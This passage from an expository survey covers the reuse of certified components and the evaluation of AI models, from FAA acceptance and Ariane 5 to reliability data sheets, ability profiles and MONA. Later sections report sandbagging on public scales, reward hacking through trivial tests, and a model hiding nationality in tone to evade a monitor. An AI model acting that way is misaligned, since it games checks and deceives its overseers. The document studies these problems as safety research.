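The FAA confirms that it has accepted a component in a letter to the supplier, but only after it has certified a product, or authorised equipment, that uses the component. If the equipment depends heavily on a particular aircraft, the agency typically waits until it has also approved the installation. The component therefore has to pass in one real system before it is accepted for reuse. The letter normally identifies that system, along with the assumptions, the known problems and any extra work the first integrator did. It therefore records much of the context that, when left out, makes old judgments of AI answers hard to interpret.

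Acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next. If the component is unchanged and the new project stays within the letter's limitations, the FAA may not need to review the component's evidence again. But the new integrator still has to assess safety, performance and installation in its own system, meet all the applicable objectives, and investigate problems earlier users had. Any of these checks can lead the FAA to review the evidence again.

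Any change to the component ends its accepted status until it passes again as part of a project. The supplier must keep a list of all companies that buy or use the component, so that news of a problem in one aircraft can reach the makers of the others. If the FAA orders a correction to any system that contains the component, the component may also lose its reusable status.

The circular warns that the first project will probably need extra resources and that later ones should need fewer. Soon after the circular came out, Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing the cost against uncertain benefits. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a supplier that expects only one or two customers.

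### Safety contracts

Researchers have tried to make assumptions of use more precise by writing them as contracts. A safety contract pairs an assumption $A$ with a guarantee $G$: if $A$ holds in the component's surroundings, then $G$ holds for the component. Graydon and Bate give an example from the fuel gauge. A small program turns a sensor reading $f_i$ into a percentage $f_o$:

$$f_o = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(100,\ \left\lfloor 100 \cdot \frac{f_i - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}} \right\rfloor\right)\right),$$

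where $f_{\min}$ is the reading for an empty tank and $f_{\max}$ the reading for a full one. If these are 200 and 1,000, a reading of 400 means the tank is 25% full. The guarantee is that the output follows this formula. The assumptions include a float-type sensor and a single processor. A vehicle that runs on liquefied gas needs a different type of sensor, so the contract promises nothing there.

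A component can also meet its contract while the system becomes dangerous. Suppose the sensor fails and sends a reading of 1,023. The formula gives 102% and the program cuts this to 100%, which meets the contract, but the driver of a nearly empty vehicle sees a full tank. Graydon and Bate warn about this kind of misunderstanding, in which a reader of the contract expects a hardware error to produce no output when it produces the highest value.

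A contract can specify a relationship instead of a fixed number. In the wheel loaders, a timer switches off the positioning software if the arm takes too long, because slow movement may mean hydraulic fluid is leaking. The contract sets the timer at 1 to 1.2 times the arm's normal lifting time. That is 10 to 12 seconds for the large machine and about 5 to 6 for the small one, whose arm is twice as fast. An integrator who copied a 12-second setting to the small machine would let a leaking arm run twice as long as the contract allows.

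Šljivo and colleagues distinguish between strong contracts, whose assumptions every system must meet, and weak ones, which apply only in some systems. The timer contract is strong. One weak contract guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 and the machinery adds at most 0.01 of error. The software adds the remaining 0.01. The large loader doesn't meet these conditions, so its integrator does without that guarantee.

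#### What contracts leave out

Graydon and Bate have three main objections. The first is that a supplier who writes a component's contract without knowing the system has to guess what the component's users will need to know. For example, a component might briefly block all interrupts, the signals that make a processor respond to urgent events. The supplier might think this too ordinary to mention, but it could be dangerous in a system that has to react within a millisecond.

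The second objection is that nobody can be sure of having listed every assumption. People do not reliably notice what their software depends on, and no proof can show that a formal model hasn't oversimplified the world. An integrator who has confirmed every stated assumption must therefore still analyse the hazards of the complete system.

Finally, much of the supplier's evidence doesn't apply to the final system. Suppliers often deliver source code, which the integrator compiles for its own processor. A different compiler can introduce errors or change the program's memory use and running time. The integrator can reuse the supplier's test plan but has to run the tests again. Graydon and Bate suggest labelling each contract with the strength of its evidence and whether it might still change, so that nobody mistakes a rough estimate of running time for a guarantee.

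These objections are convincing against certifying a system by matching contracts automatically, but they matter less when an engineer uses contracts to choose a component or to identify which evidence to renew. Šljivo and colleagues accept part of the criticism, since they leave some assumptions in ordinary language and have people judge whether the contracts satisfy the safety requirements.

### Ariane 5

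On June 4, 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed this way.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it, presumably because engineers didn't want to change software that worked.

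While it ran, the function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. This was true of the velocity-related number on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the number grew in proportion, even a fourfold margin would have been too small.

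About 37 seconds after ignition began, the number became too large and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required. The active unit ran identical software and failed 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up under aerodynamic forces.

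Some engineers knew about the limit, and several project partners had agreed on which variables to protect. But the source code didn't record the reason, and the large volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification. Someone comparing the specification with the software's limits would therefore have lacked the trajectory and had trouble finding the limits.

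#### What each scheme would have required

The Ariane 5 case is a useful test of ISO 26262 and AC 20-148, although both came later and neither applies to rockets. Under the car industry's approach, the supplier would have listed the highest horizontal velocity that the software could handle while the alignment function was running. The Ariane 5 team would have compared that figure with the planned trajectory and found the mismatch. It could then have protected the conversion or switched the function off at lift-off, as the inquiry later recommended. Lions thought that declaring the equipment's limits would have exposed the problem.

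The approach would have prevented the Ariane 5 accident even if nobody had recorded the limit. ISO 26262 requires integrators to deal with functions they don't need, for example by making sure those functions stay off, and Ariane 5 didn't need the alignment function after lift-off.

The American rule would have required the limit to be stated on the data sheet and a fresh assessment for Ariane 5, regardless of how the component had performed on Ariane 4. It also requires both supplier and integrator to test how a reusable component responds to values outside the expected range. A test with a high enough horizontal velocity would have shut the unit down on the ground. The check on earlier service would have given false reassurance, because no Ariane 4 flight had reached that velocity.

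In the safety contracts that Šljivo and colleagues use, an assumption can only concern things outside the component, and the variable that overflowed was inside it. Knowing that "this variable stays below 32,767" would not have helped a trajectory planner anyway. To write a contract, the supplier would have had to work out which combinations of velocity and time kept the variable within its limit. Nobody had fully done that analysis when the software was designed for Ariane 4.

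Before the accident, the project had planned to include the real inertial reference units in its simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. Anyone who approves components separately should worry that this approval helped lead the project to skip a test that would have shown the units were unsuitable.

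The other is the reluctance to change software that works. The American rule could strengthen this reluctance, because any change to a component ends its accepted status. ZVEI points out a similar drawback for cars, where removing unused functions creates a special version that no longer benefits from the component's use in other projects. A supplier can avoid much of this problem by giving each optional function a documented switch, so the integrator can turn the function off without changing the code.

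### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Better documents can preserve only the assumptions that somebody noticed, like the limit on horizontal velocity. The Ariane programme also tended to treat errors as random hardware faults, for which shutting down one unit and switching to a spare is sensible. If each unit fails at random on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on the same flight only about once in a million flights. But when both run the same faulty software, the spare offers no protection against that fault. An engineer could have filled in every line of a data sheet without thinking to record the assumption that software errors do not happen.

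Graydon and Bate want integrators to search systematically for unstated assumptions, but they give little detail on how. The Lions inquiry gave more practical advice. It recommended reviewing all the flight software to identify its unstated assumptions, and checking the range of every variable. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of each argument, not just confirm that someone had done the required checks.

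Testing the real component under realistic conditions can reveal a false assumption that nobody has identified. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual Ariane 5 trajectory and reproduced the failure. They could have run a similar test before the launch with the predicted trajectory. But the developers of the Ariane 4 software could not have done so years earlier, because they didn't have that trajectory. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that equipment suppliers would in future tell the project how their products behave and fail, and the project would tell suppliers how it would use those products in flight.

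No search will find every assumption, so the inquiry also recommended limiting the damage when one proves false. A sensor should keep sending its best estimate after an error instead of shutting down. On Ariane 5, the overflow occurred in a function that no longer served any purpose, so the units could have kept supplying good flight data.

Unstated assumptions are harder to find in components that use machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes how to build safety arguments for such components, and stresses that these arguments are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. The Ariane developers could go through their code and list seven risky variables, but a neural network's dependence on its training conditions is spread over its parameters and can't be listed in the same way. The integrator therefore has to rely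 more on tests in the final system and on safeguards that still work when the component fails.

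## Can test results be published so that each later user can apply them?

An integrator can use a supplier's assumptions of use to recognize when the supplier's test results no longer hold. If the integrator's customers only use the component with a different mix of inputs, the integrator needs a way to adjust the results. *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components* (Hamlet, Mason and Woit, around 2000) proposed a data sheet for this purpose. The supplier publishes a failure rate for each kind of input, and the integrator supplies the usage profile.

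A mechanical part can have one life expectancy for all buyers who stay within its stated limits. Software fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, not because it wears out, so the same code can be almost perfect in one product and unreliable in another.

### A failure rate for each class

The supplier first divides all possible inputs into classes that don't overlap, such as negative numbers, zero and positive numbers. It then tests the component on random inputs from each class $i$ and publishes the failure rate $f_i$. The integrator estimates $h_i$, the share of inputs in its own product that fall in class $i$. The component's reliability, or the chance that it handles an input correctly, is

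$$R = \sum_i h_i(1-f_i).$$

Suppose a component fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 20% of unusual ones. It will be 99.7% reliable in a product where 1% of inputs are unusual, and 93.9% reliable in one where 30% are. Both figures are calculated from the same two failure rates, so the supplier doesn't have to retest the component for the second product.

When one component feeds another, the second has a usage profile that no user chose. The integrator therefore runs the first component on samples from each class and records where the outputs fall among the second component's classes. If a share $t_{ij}$ of the outputs from class $i$ land in class $j$, the second component's usage profile is

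$$k_j = \sum_i h_i\,t_{ij}.$$

In Hamlet and colleagues' two-component example, component A takes a whole number $x$ between −65,535 and 65,535, calculates $\sqrt{|x-13|}$ and passes the result to component B.

| Component | Class of input | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Negative | 0.01 |
| A | Zero | 0 |
| A | Positive | 0.001 |
| B | Zero or less | 0.1 |
| B | 1 to 10 | 0 |
| B | 11 to 100 | 0 |
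| B | Above 100 | 0.02 |

In the first product, 30% of A's inputs are negative, 10% are zero and 60% are positive. A's reliability is

$$0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.999 \approx 0.996.$$

Hamlet and colleagues printed 0.896, because they entered a failure rate of 1 for the input zero where their own data sheet has 0.

They sampled 1,000 values from each of A's two large classes. A's output was above 100 for about 85.0% of the negative inputs and 83.6% of the positive ones. For an input of zero, A outputs about 3.6, which B always handles correctly. The share of B's inputs above 100 is therefore $0.3 \times 0.850 + 0.6 \times 0.836 \approx 0.757$. All the other sampled inputs to B fell in classes without failures, so B's reliability is $1 - 0.757 \times 0.02 \approx 0.985$. The pair's reliability is the product of A's and B's, about 0.981.

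Suppose a second customer's inputs are 90% negative, 5% zero and 5% positive. A's reliability falls to 0.991, B's to 0.984 and the pair's to about 0.975. The pair now fails about a third more often. The integrator can calculate this from the same data sheets before building anything.

### A floor without a usage profile

The formula is also useful to an overseer who knows nothing about the shares. Reliability is a weighted average over the classes, so it can't be lower than in the worst class:

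$$R \ge 1 - \max_i f_i.$$

This floor is 0.99 for A and 0.9 for B. Multiplying them gives 0.891 for the pair, which is too low because A very rarely sends B inputs from B's worst class. Both components do worst when all of A's inputs are negative. A's reliability is then 0.99 and B's is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.02 = 0.983$, so the pair's floor is about 0.973, which is close to the reliability the second customer got.

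The wider the gap between success rates on the best and worst input classes, the more there is to gain from studying users. For A the gap is one percentage point, so even knowing exactly how it will be used would barely change a decision. For the component that fails on 20% of unusual inputs, the gap is almost 20 points. An integrator that can't find out how common those inputs are could block them, which would raise the lowest possible overall success rate to that of the next-worst class.

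The floor also depends on the published failure rates. The rates above zero in the example came from random tests that found no failures, so they are upper bounds. Each class needs its own tests. By the rule of three, a data sheet with 50 classes and an upper bound of 0.001 for each would take about 150,000 tests with no failures. This supports Stafford and McGregor's doubt that the approach would scale.

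### Uneven use within a class

The supplier tests each class by picking inputs evenly from it, but a user may send mostly a few of them. In the example, A turns an input of 13 into 0, which belongs to B's worst class. Only one positive input in 65,535 has this result, so a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. If a product sends A only 13s, B will either handle every resulting zero correctly or fail on every one, because software that fails on an input fails on it every time. The formula would still predict a reliability of about 98%.

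The floor can therefore fail as well. It protects against an unexpected mix of classes, but not against an unexpected mix of inputs within a class. A hostile user will look for the inputs that fail, which resemble the triggers in Srivastava's proof.

Mason (2002), in *Probabilistic Analysis for Component Reliability Composition*, tried to make it more defensible to sample inputs evenly by grouping them into classes according to how the program runs. All inputs in a class follow the same sequence of instructions and have the same requirement in the specification. One of his examples is a small program that divides 20 by its input, then returns the input if the result is below 3 and returns 3 otherwise. If the inputs −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 are equally common, the program divides by zero 20% of the time, returns 3 60% of the time and returns the input itself 20% of the time.

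A larger program can have an unlimited number of paths. Mason's method finds the most frequently used ones first and counts everything it hasn't explored as a failure. If the explored paths cover 95% of use and fail 1% of the time, reliability is at least $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 94\%$, and this bound rises as the search continues. Unlike the worst-class floor, this bound requires a usage profile to show what share of use the explored paths cover.

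The calculations also grow exponentially with the number of independent inputs and the length of the computation, and in 2002 they couldn't handle text or lists. In *Probabilistic Program Analysis for Software Component Reliability*, a thesis on the same approach, Mason called it "possible, if not currently plausible".

### Independent parts and known users

Multiplying the two reliabilities assumes that A and B fail independently. But if A calls B and waits for the answer, A can't be correct when B is wrong. Hamlet and colleagues therefore split A at the call and treat the two parts as separate components. A faulty A may also send B inputs that a correct A never would, in which case the integrator calculates the wrong usage profile for B. They found some ways to make such errors conservative, but did not solve the problem.

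Published test results are even harder to apply to backup components, because experiments have found that even separately written versions of a program often fail on the same inputs. The theory doesn't cover such shared failures.

The supplier and the integrator must also mean the same thing by "failure". Stafford and McGregor point out that a supplier may count only the times a component stops running, while the integrator is worried about wrong values. The published failure rate would then be irrelevant to the integrator, even though it was accurate.

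For unknown uses, the most important assumption is that the integrator knows its own usage profile. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram give several reasons to doubt this in *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty*. In industrial control systems, complicated sequences of events activate the components, and engineers can hardly estimate in advance how often those sequences will occur. One profile may not describe how different customers use a product, and people change how they use it when it gains new functions.

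Their answer is to give the shares and the reliabilities a mean and a variance, and to calculate how the uncertainty carries over to the whole system. For one component with two classes and known failure rates, the simplest version of their method gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = (f_1-f_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_1).$$

For the component that fails on 20% of unusual inputs and 0.1% of others, an integrator who expects 10% of inputs to be unusual, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, would estimate reliability at 97.9%, with a standard deviation of about one point. If the component failed on only 1% of unusual inputs, the same uncertainty about users would give a standard deviation of only 0.05 points. But someone still has to estimate the 5-point standard deviation, and an integrator with no customers yet may have little basis for doing so.

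Stafford and McGregor considered an easier format, in which the supplier publishes one reliability figure for each typical way of using the component. There might be one figure for people who use it through a screen and another for programs that call it directly. An integrator can choose between two descriptions more easily than it can estimate a long list of shares, but it may find that neither fits.

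There is little evidence that any of this works in practice. Hamlet and colleagues mention one preliminary experiment, on the Unix search program grep, with "promising results". Stafford and McGregor planned to run 30 combinations of audio components 100 times each, but they made the components fail at random. Because the failures didn't depend on the input, the experiment could test the multiplication but not the use of a usage profile.

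### Sorting an AI model's tasks by what they demand

Classes are even harder to define for a language model. A neural network carries out much the same operations on every text, so Mason's paths would hardly separate the inputs it handles well from the others. Sorting by subject doesn't work either, because "mathematics" includes both adding two numbers and proving a theorem.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating what it takes to answer a question, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven measure cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five measure kinds of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate percentage shows how hard it is to guess the answer. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900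 ratings, it agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, who were all co-authors.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The average score is the result of the reliability formula when the usage profile is the benchmark's mix of questions. The ability estimate is mostly independent of that mix.

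A later user can have a language model rate how much of each ability a sample of the user's own tasks demands, then compare those ratings with the tested model's published ability profile. The user doesn't have to run the tested model or show its developer the tasks. In one illustration, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would expect the model to fail the task because its second ability is two levels too low.

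Turning that comparison into a probability is harder. The paper's most transparent formula applies the S-shaped curve to each gap between ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$. Here, $\sigma(a_i - d_i)$ gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The geometric mean of these four is 52%, so the three adequate abilities largely hide the one that falls short. Training a separate predictor for each model on its record of right and wrong answers gave better results. Each predictor takes the 18 ratings and the guessing percentage and returns a chance of success.

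### How well the profiles predict

Zhou and colleagues measured a predictor's accuracy by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rated the model as more likely to succeed on a random question the model got right than on a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The table gives averages from the 2025 preprint over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

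| Information used by the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand ratings and guessability | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The full question, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| An average of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Only how unusual, long and guessable the question is | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

A fine-tuned language model does as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but the ratings' advantage grows as the questions become less familiar. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. However, the last row of the table shows that much of the predictive success comes from features that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge.

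Microsoft's page *ADeLe* reports that the method's predictions for models such as GPT-4o have "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 405B on familiar tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.83 on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct, so a user can't infer a 12% error rate from it.

Prediction was worse for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, with AUROC falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a lack of questions hard enough to challenge such models. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the original questions would be even less useful for finding where they fail. To fix this, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales for everything now rated 5 or above.

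The "new" benchmarks were also fairly similar to the old ones. Zhou and colleagues chose questions with one objectively correct answer and removed those that were ambiguous or that two AI graders scored differently. The preprint therefore can't show how well the method predicts success on open-ended requests, which made up most of the queries in Malaviya and colleagues' study.

An ability profile also doesn't provide a useful minimum success rate by itself, since every model fails if the demands are high enough, but a user who can limit the demands gets one. On the standard curve in the simple formula, an ability of 4.3 means a 79% chance of success at level 3 and 96% at level 1, provided nothing else about the task is difficult. This may be enough for choosing between two models, but the corresponding failure rates of 21% and 4% are much higher than the 1% and 0.1% on component A's data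 sheet.

An overseer also has to trust that the developer's model performed as well as it could on the tests. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the public scales to choose which questions a model fails on purpose. If the model failed mainly at high levels of demand, its results would look like those of a model that was actually weak.

### Better scales and added tendencies

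The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. Roughly one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a level 4 question. But Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for a well-known puzzle that most schoolchildren can solve, about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to fix the levels by starting from real people's results. It then uses a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, so the new levels depend on the quality of those estimates.

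*Scales++* (2025) uses the demand ratings to pick a smaller set of test questions, so each profile takes less testing. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes profiles more specific by estimating the chance that a model has mastered each of 28 mostly mathematical skills. For DeepSeek's models, this estimate averaged 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. Such estimates would help someone choose a model for a known mathematical job, but they are of little use for jobs outside mathematics.

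Adding tendencies to the profile seems to improve predictions on some tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. Romero and colleagues report this gain for the tendency to answer without enough knowledge, on tests where half of the questions couldn't be answered from the supplied passage. Researchers had prompted the models to show these tendencies, so the gain may be smaller for models as people normally use them.

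Romero and colleagues have since published scales and test questions for 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to a need for power. To check the questions, they had a language model work out which range of a tendency each of 8,374 questions required. Its answer matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Nobody has yet used the full set to predict a model's behaviour on real work.

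### When harm depends on the user's purpose

An ability profile predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, whatever the reason for the request. A defender and an attacker who ask a model to find a flaw in the same code make the same demands on it, so it is equally likely to succeed for both.

Return to the capability whose good uses are worth 1 and whose bad uses are worth −20. If the model succeeds with probability $s$ at either, and failed attempts are worth nothing, the average value per attempt is

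$$V = s\,(1 - 21q),$$

where $q$ is the share of bad attempts. A better estimate of $s$ makes the total gain or loss more precise, but it can't change the sign. Release still breaks even when about 4.8% of attempts are bad, and the profile contains nothing about $q$.

A profile does help when the harmful task demands something that the useful ones don't. If the model succeeds at good uses with probability $s_g$ and at bad ones with probability $s_b$, the break-even share is

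$$q = \frac{s_g}{s_g + 20\,s_b}.$$

With success rates of 90% and 10%, the break-even share rises to about 31%. An overseer could then approve the model despite knowing very little about its users. But the estimate of $s_b$ must be accurate for tasks that ordinary benchmarks don't include, and it stops holding once users add tools or further training. The calculation also assumes that each attacker tries only once. With ten independent attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 10% to 65%, and the break-even share falls to about 6%.

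Whether an answer succeeds can also depend on who asks. The question about losing weight without a gym gets the same demand ratings whether a healthy adult or a teenager recovering from anorexia asks it, so a profile can't show that the standard answer is dangerous for the teenager.

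## How can an overseer judge a skill that an AI agent will reuse?

An AI agent can learn a skill on one task and use it much later on a task with a different goal. Researchers have studied a simple version of this problem, where only the goal changes and the world stays the same, in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding what they do. Their main idea is to record a skill's effects separately from how much those effects are worth in a particular task. This resembles the data sheet for software components, where the supplier's failure rates stay fixed and each integrator adds its own usage profile.

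### Storing effects apart from their value

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) worked this out in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each step an agent takes by a list of features $\phi$, such as how many chairs and tables it makes. A task is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the reward for a step is $\phi \cdot w$. For a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the successor features are

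$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The first formula gives the expected total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later effects count for less. The second formula turns those totals into a value for one task.

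Suppose one skill yields 5 chairs and 1 table, and another yields 1 chair and 4 tables. If every item sells for 1, the skills are worth 6 and 5. If the price of a table rises to 3, they are worth 8 and 13, and the agent can work this out without practising again. It can also switch between skills by always taking the action that has the highest estimated value under any of its stored policies. If those estimates are exact, this does at least as well as the best single skill.

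Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy for a new task $w_i$:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\|w_i-w_j\| + \varepsilon\right).$$

Here $\min_j\|w_i-w_j\|$ is the distance from the new task to the nearest one the agent has mastered, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the feature list, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, a distance of 0.1 and no errors, the loss is at most $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, compared with a best possible return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ if no step can earn more than 1. An overseer could accept that loss without watching the agent attempt the new task.

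But the guarantee weakens quickly. At a distance of 0.5, the limit on the loss is 10, which equals the best return and so guarantees nothing if rewards are never negative. An error of 0.1 in the stored values, only 1% of the best return, adds 2 to the possible loss. Keeping every task within 0.1 of a known one also takes a large library. A simple grid needs 64 skills if tasks have two weights between 0 and 1, and 10,000 if they have four.

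Agents can improve at tasks they haven't practised. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm practised reaching four of 12 targets and also got better at reaching the other eight. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already listed the later uses. If a later user cares about noise and the designers didn't include it as a feature, the overseer can't use the record to judge how noisy the skill is. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks that the features cannot fully express, but the overseer still can't learn from them what was left out. In the example, an unrecorded harm of 0.1 per step could add up to a loss of 1.

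### Practising without a goal

An agent can also practise before anyone gives it a goal. One family of methods rewards it for developing skills that lead to different situations, so that an observer could guess the skill from the situation. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analysed these methods in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*.

They proved that each skill learned this way is the best policy for some goal, but that the skills together don't cover every goal. Apart from special symmetrical cases, the agent learns at most as many distinct skills as there are situations. In a world with ten situations and four actions in each, up to $4^{10}$ policies, or about a million, could be the best one for some goal, but the agent would learn at most ten of them.

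The skills are more useful as a starting point. For example, an agent might be able to spend its time in any of three rooms and later have to stay in one of them. Eysenbach and colleagues' measure of how much the agent must adapt equals $\ln(1/p)$ here, where $p$ is the share of time it used to spend in the required room. If it divided its time equally, the measure is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for every room. If it spent 80% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the measure is 0.22 for the first room and 2.30 for the other two. The equal division has the lowest worst-case value, and it is the average of the three skills "stay in room 1", "stay in room 2" and "stay in room 3".

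Eysenbach and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Averaging over the learned skills gives the starting point that does best when the goal is the least favourable one, counting both lost reward and how much the agent must adapt. The proof assumes that the agent can directly change how often it visits each situation, which is an idealisation because real agents have to discover by trial and error how to change those frequencies.

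The "worst" goal in this theorem is the one the agent is least prepared for, regardless of how harmful it is. Broad practice therefore prepares an agent for goals the overseer would reject as well as for useful ones.

### Asking what the overseer would approve

Both theories assume that somebody will eventually express the goal as a reward. If the reward is badly chosen, the agent may learn to earn it in ways its designers don't want, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents. Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a fixed goal.

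Having an overseer rate an agent's actions, rather than giving the agent a goal, is attractive when nobody can foresee the later uses, because the overseer doesn't have to decide in advance what the agent should do in each one. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm under this approach. An overseer who rates actions carelessly would probably get an agent that makes only a weak effort, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work against its users. The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

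The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best option a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. Suppose the overseer instead gives a needless detour 0.999, because it wastes only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating is then

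$$0.99 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.999,$$

and the agent takes the detour. Ratings that record only which option is best leave out the strength of the preference, as do the comparisons that train reward models.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

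$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

If an early step sets up a trick that earns reward later, that reward doesn't reinforce the early step. The overseer doesn't need to detect the trick, as long as the early step doesn't look especially useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

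In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the loan as small relative to income for a Welsh applicant, but emphasised how little money was left after expenses for an English applicant with identical finances. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

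That result provides little evidence about the value of the overseer's approval. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. The short-sighted training seems to have caused most of the effect.

#### When the overseer's foresight is poor

The researchers used the third setting, a simple grid world, to test bad foresight directly. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the episode. A cheating agent uses one box to block the camera and then pushes both into the hole for a double reward. The researchers computed approval scores from a policy that behaved as intended, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the scores.

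With accurate scores, an agent that considered only the next step did the job properly. With noisier scores, the agent had to consider more of its future rewards to finish the task, but if it looked too far ahead, it cheated by blocking the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without cheating. But the researchers could find that horizon because they knew what cheating looked like, and an overseer who can't recognise it would have trouble choosing one.

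Random noise in an overseer's ratings is a mild error because it doesn't consistently favour any one behaviour, but if the overseer regularly overrates something, the agent will learn to do it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user or writing code that looks up the expected answers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the ideal overseer with two trained models, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts cheating. This makes approval easy to produce, but somebody must first supply examples of cheating.

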